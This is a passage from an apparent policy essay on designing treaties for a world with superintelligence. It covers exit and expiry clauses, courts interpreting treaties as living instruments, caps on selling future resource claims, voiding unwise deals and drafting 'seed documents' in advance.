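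However, the terms could change without the consent of members outside the council, and those members would lose a lot by leaving. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a country that wants to withdraw must cite extraordinary events and give twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The others may still attack it afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. These rules make sense for a ban, which is meant to prevent countries from leaving to build superintelligence. In a treaty that shares power, the same rules would let two leaders worsen the terms for members that would lose too much by leaving.

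Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a "fundamental change of circumstances" can also sometimes release a party, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement got a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the drafters of a treaty for a world after superintelligence would have foreseen almost any upheaval, at least in outline, so they should probably write exit terms into the treaty instead of relying on this rule.

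### What a deadline does

Finke recommends that an agreement limiting AI training should last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit safely, and the parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire. States took a similar approach to the ozone layer, agreeing in 1985 to do research and settling the restrictions later, but Finke would have the restrictions apply from the start.

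The reason for waiting is that nobody yet knows which conditions would show that AI had become safe enough. Simple conditions are easy to manipulate. For example, if the parties agreed to relax the limit after two years without a serious AI accident, somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause one.

Much depends on what happens if the talks fail. Under Finke's proposal the limit ends, so a country that wants to race can do so by rejecting every set of conditions. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so a council member that benefits from the limits can keep them in place by blocking amendments. No default is neutral, so drafters have to decide which kind of obstruction worries them more.

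An expiry date can leave countries without a treaty. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was set to last ten years and could be extended by up to five more, which the two countries did in 2021. When it expired in 2026, they had nothing ready to replace it. Treaties without an expiry date have also ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after thirty years, and in 2019 it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations.

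Parties can disappear too. The Soviet Union broke up less than six months after signing the original START treaty. The treaty survived because Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to take over the Soviet Union's obligations. If a party might split into a thousand digital copies, its treaty would need a rule about which copies inherit the party's obligations.

Forethought raises two objections to fixed-term treaties. A party that has grown stronger will demand better terms at renewal, and both parties may race to be the stronger one by then. Suppose two equal powers divide everything evenly for twenty years, and one grows 5% a year faster than the other, ending up about 2.7 times as strong. If the new treaty divides everything in proportion to strength, the split becomes roughly 73 to 27. The slower power can foresee this, so it has a reason to cheat well before the treaty expires.

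Something like this happened between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships. When Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave at the end of 1936, its navy was already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. Finke expects AI developers to behave similarly, preparing for a bigger effort as soon as they are confident that a limit will lapse.

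However, a deadline doesn't have to ruin cooperation. Suppose each term in the previous section's repeated game lasts five years, and a power values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. It should then keep its word even in the final year if it expects at least a 23% chance of renewal each time. It therefore makes sense to negotiate a renewal early, before either side stops expecting one. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that one side could win permanently, which would make cheating more tempting.

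Renegotiation can also help the weaker side. Intelsat, the model for Forethought's AI project, began under interim agreements. According to Forethought's essay on improving the future, making them temporary helped bring in countries other than the United States. Talks on a permanent agreement began after five years, and it came into force four years later. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement capped any one member at 40%.

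The opposite happened with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It was set to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons thereby gave up a deadline they could have used to press the nuclear powers to disarm. But a deadline helps weaker members only if the stronger members still need them, which might not be the case after superintelligence.

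**Setting an expiry date.** Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He got the number by using mortality tables to estimate how long it would take for half of the adults then alive to die. A 19-year limit would mean little to people who did not age, or to digital minds whose generations lasted a week.

Forethought's essay suggests that a law could instead expire once the world has done a set amount of computation. Suppose the limit is as much computation as the world would do in twenty years at today's rate. If computing power doubles every year, the law lasts just under four years, and if it doubles every month, about seven months. This would roughly tie the law's lifespan to the pace of change. But a party that wanted the law to end early could run its computers on pointless tasks, so the parties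 would have to agree on which computation counted.

### When judges update the text

In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assault. He complained under the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids degrading punishment but does not mention birching. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 1978, by six votes to one. It called the Convention "a living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions, and took account of the standards then accepted in European countries.

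A court that interprets a treaty on superintelligence could decide that a protection for "persons" covers digital minds, or that a limit on "data centres" covers computers in orbit, without waiting for an amendment that one party could block.

Critics usually complain that judges are changing what states agreed to. In May 2025, nine European leaders, concerned mainly about migration, asked in a letter published by the Danish Prime Minister's Office whether the court had sometimes stretched the Convention too far beyond its original intentions. In *Alain Berset on the joint letter*, the Council of Europe's secretary general accepted that democracies should be open to reflection but insisted that the court is not an external body.

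A year later, all 46 member governments adopted a declaration in Chișinău, Moldova, which is reproduced in EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation*. The governments repeated that the Convention is a living instrument but wanted the threshold for inhuman treatment to stay "high and constant". Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration* calls this a slightly unusual use of the doctrine, which lawyers normally invoke to justify broader protection. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the governments dropped several harsher demands from the draft, most likely because all of them had to agree. Needleman (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, notes that the declaration is not binding and does not amend the Convention, though it could carry political weight.

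The complaint has some force, since the governments that signed the Convention in 1950 probably did not expect all of the court's later rulings. But their successors could have rewritten the Convention together or left it, and nearly all have kept it as it is. Instead, they argue with the judges in public, and the judges can take their objections into account. This seems a reasonable way to keep an old text useful, as long as both sides understand the argument and the losing side obeys. Russia ignored many of the court's judgments for years before the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022.

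A court that follows prevailing standards could also reduce protections. Tyrer won partly because European opinion had turned against beating children. If most parties to a future treaty grew hostile to digital minds, such a court might decide that "persons" no longer included them. The drafters could let judges extend a guarantee but not shrink it, and let a large majority of the parties overturn an extension within, say, two years. The parties would need to understand the judges' reasoning, which may be impossible if the judge is a superintelligence.

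### Limits on what anyone can sign away

Forethought's paper on early deals suggests that a first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about twenty years and leave the rest for later, which would avoid repeating the mistake of the Treaty of Tordesillas. The essay on improving the future adds that any new space law could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Such a clause might pass easily now, while few people care about it.

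But control of nearby resources could determine who gets the distant ones. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A power that secured just 1% of that output would have ten million times the energy the Earth receives, and could probably dictate terms when talks about other stars began. A short agreement therefore has to limit inequality within the solar system, even if it doesn't cover galaxies.

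Forethought also considers a cap on how much of their eventual claim on future resources any individual may stake, for example 10%. Russia's privatisation vouchers show why this might be needed. The people who sold them cheaply were struggling with very high inflation and had no experience of shares. Under a 10% cap, they would have kept nine tenths of their holdings however badly they judged the price. The cap would have to apply to the total staked over time, because a person who could sell a tenth of what remained every year would have only about 12% left after twenty years.

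A cap on how much anyone may sell would not correct an unequal start. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that Plan A's epilogue would make today's wealth inequality permanent in space. If governments auctioned the galaxies, the rich could buy most of them without anyone exceeding the sales cap. Forethought's other suggestion, a cap on how much anyone may own, would address this more directly.

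A limit like Forethought's 10% figure would also work well for states, though Forethought does not apply it to them. Suppose the United States and China, in its example of an even race for 10,000 units, agreed to share a tenth of the total equally and race for the rest. The winner would finish with 9,500 units and the loser with 500. If both had logarithmic utility, each would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 for a race without a deal and 5,000 for an even split of everything. A small deal would therefore provide much of an even split's protection against losing, while leaving most of the future undecided. The race would still be dangerous, and the winner would still have to keep its promise.

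**Voiding bad deals.** Courts can already cancel some contracts made under duress, by mistake or on outrageously unfair terms. Forethought would consider also letting a judge undo a deal that was foolish given what the parties could have known when they made it. A bet that merely turned out badly would stand, since in any bet one side does worse than it hoped. The parties could also agree that the deal is void if a future AI model judges it ill-conceived.

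This could protect people who sell a galaxy for a month's rent. It would be riskier between great powers, because the loser would always have a reason to claim that the deal had been a mistake, and an early deal is valuable only if the winner cannot escape it. The remedy may also come too late, because a judge cannot return a star that the buyer has already used up. It would be safer to allow challenges only for a fixed period and to bar the buyer from using the resources until it ends.

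**Permanent guarantees.** The treaty could put some terms beyond the reach of any later majority, such as a minimum share for humans or a ban on creating miserable minds. The US Constitution is a reason to keep the list short. Its drafters barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress stop the import of slaves. They also guaranteed that no state would lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The most populous state then had about 13 times as many people as the least populous, and the ratio is now nearly 70 to 1.

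Both clauses protected bargains between those who held power at the time. Guarantees that protect anyone who might later be weak seem less likely to age badly. The drafters would also have to make the amendment procedure hard to change. Otherwise a majority could abolish the rule that protects the guarantees, and then the guarantees themselves.

### Drafting before the crisis

Leaders may have little time to think when they negotiate treaties for a world with superintelligence, perhaps at an emergency summit. They would probably borrow whatever wording was available, which is the case for publishing "seed documents" now. These are draft principles and clauses that negotiators could use when they need them.

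The first Geneva Convention began in roughly this way. The Swiss businessman Henri Dunant saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and wrote a book proposing ways to help the wounded. A committee of five in Geneva took up his ideas, and twelve states signed the Convention in 1864. AI companies may already be writing another kind of seed document when they publish the principles they want their models to follow, especially if those models help design their successors.

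People who disagree about the best future may still agree on some futures to rule out. A 2026 version of this argument lists four: an immortal sadistic dictator, forcing people to live forever, one stagnant culture everywhere, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. Such a list is easier to agree on than a plan for the galaxies, and it leaves later generations more choice. It would still need a good deal of work, because any ruler accused of being a sadistic dictator would deny it, and somebody would have to decide when a culture had stagnated. The ban on minds that lie about suffering is more precise, but inspectors would need a way to tell what a mind feels.

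Drafting early also risks lock-in, because hasty wording can last a long time. Nobody has formally amended the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 in almost sixty years. It refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the others were an afterthought, although Forethought points out that those in our solar system alone contain vastly more resources than the Moon.
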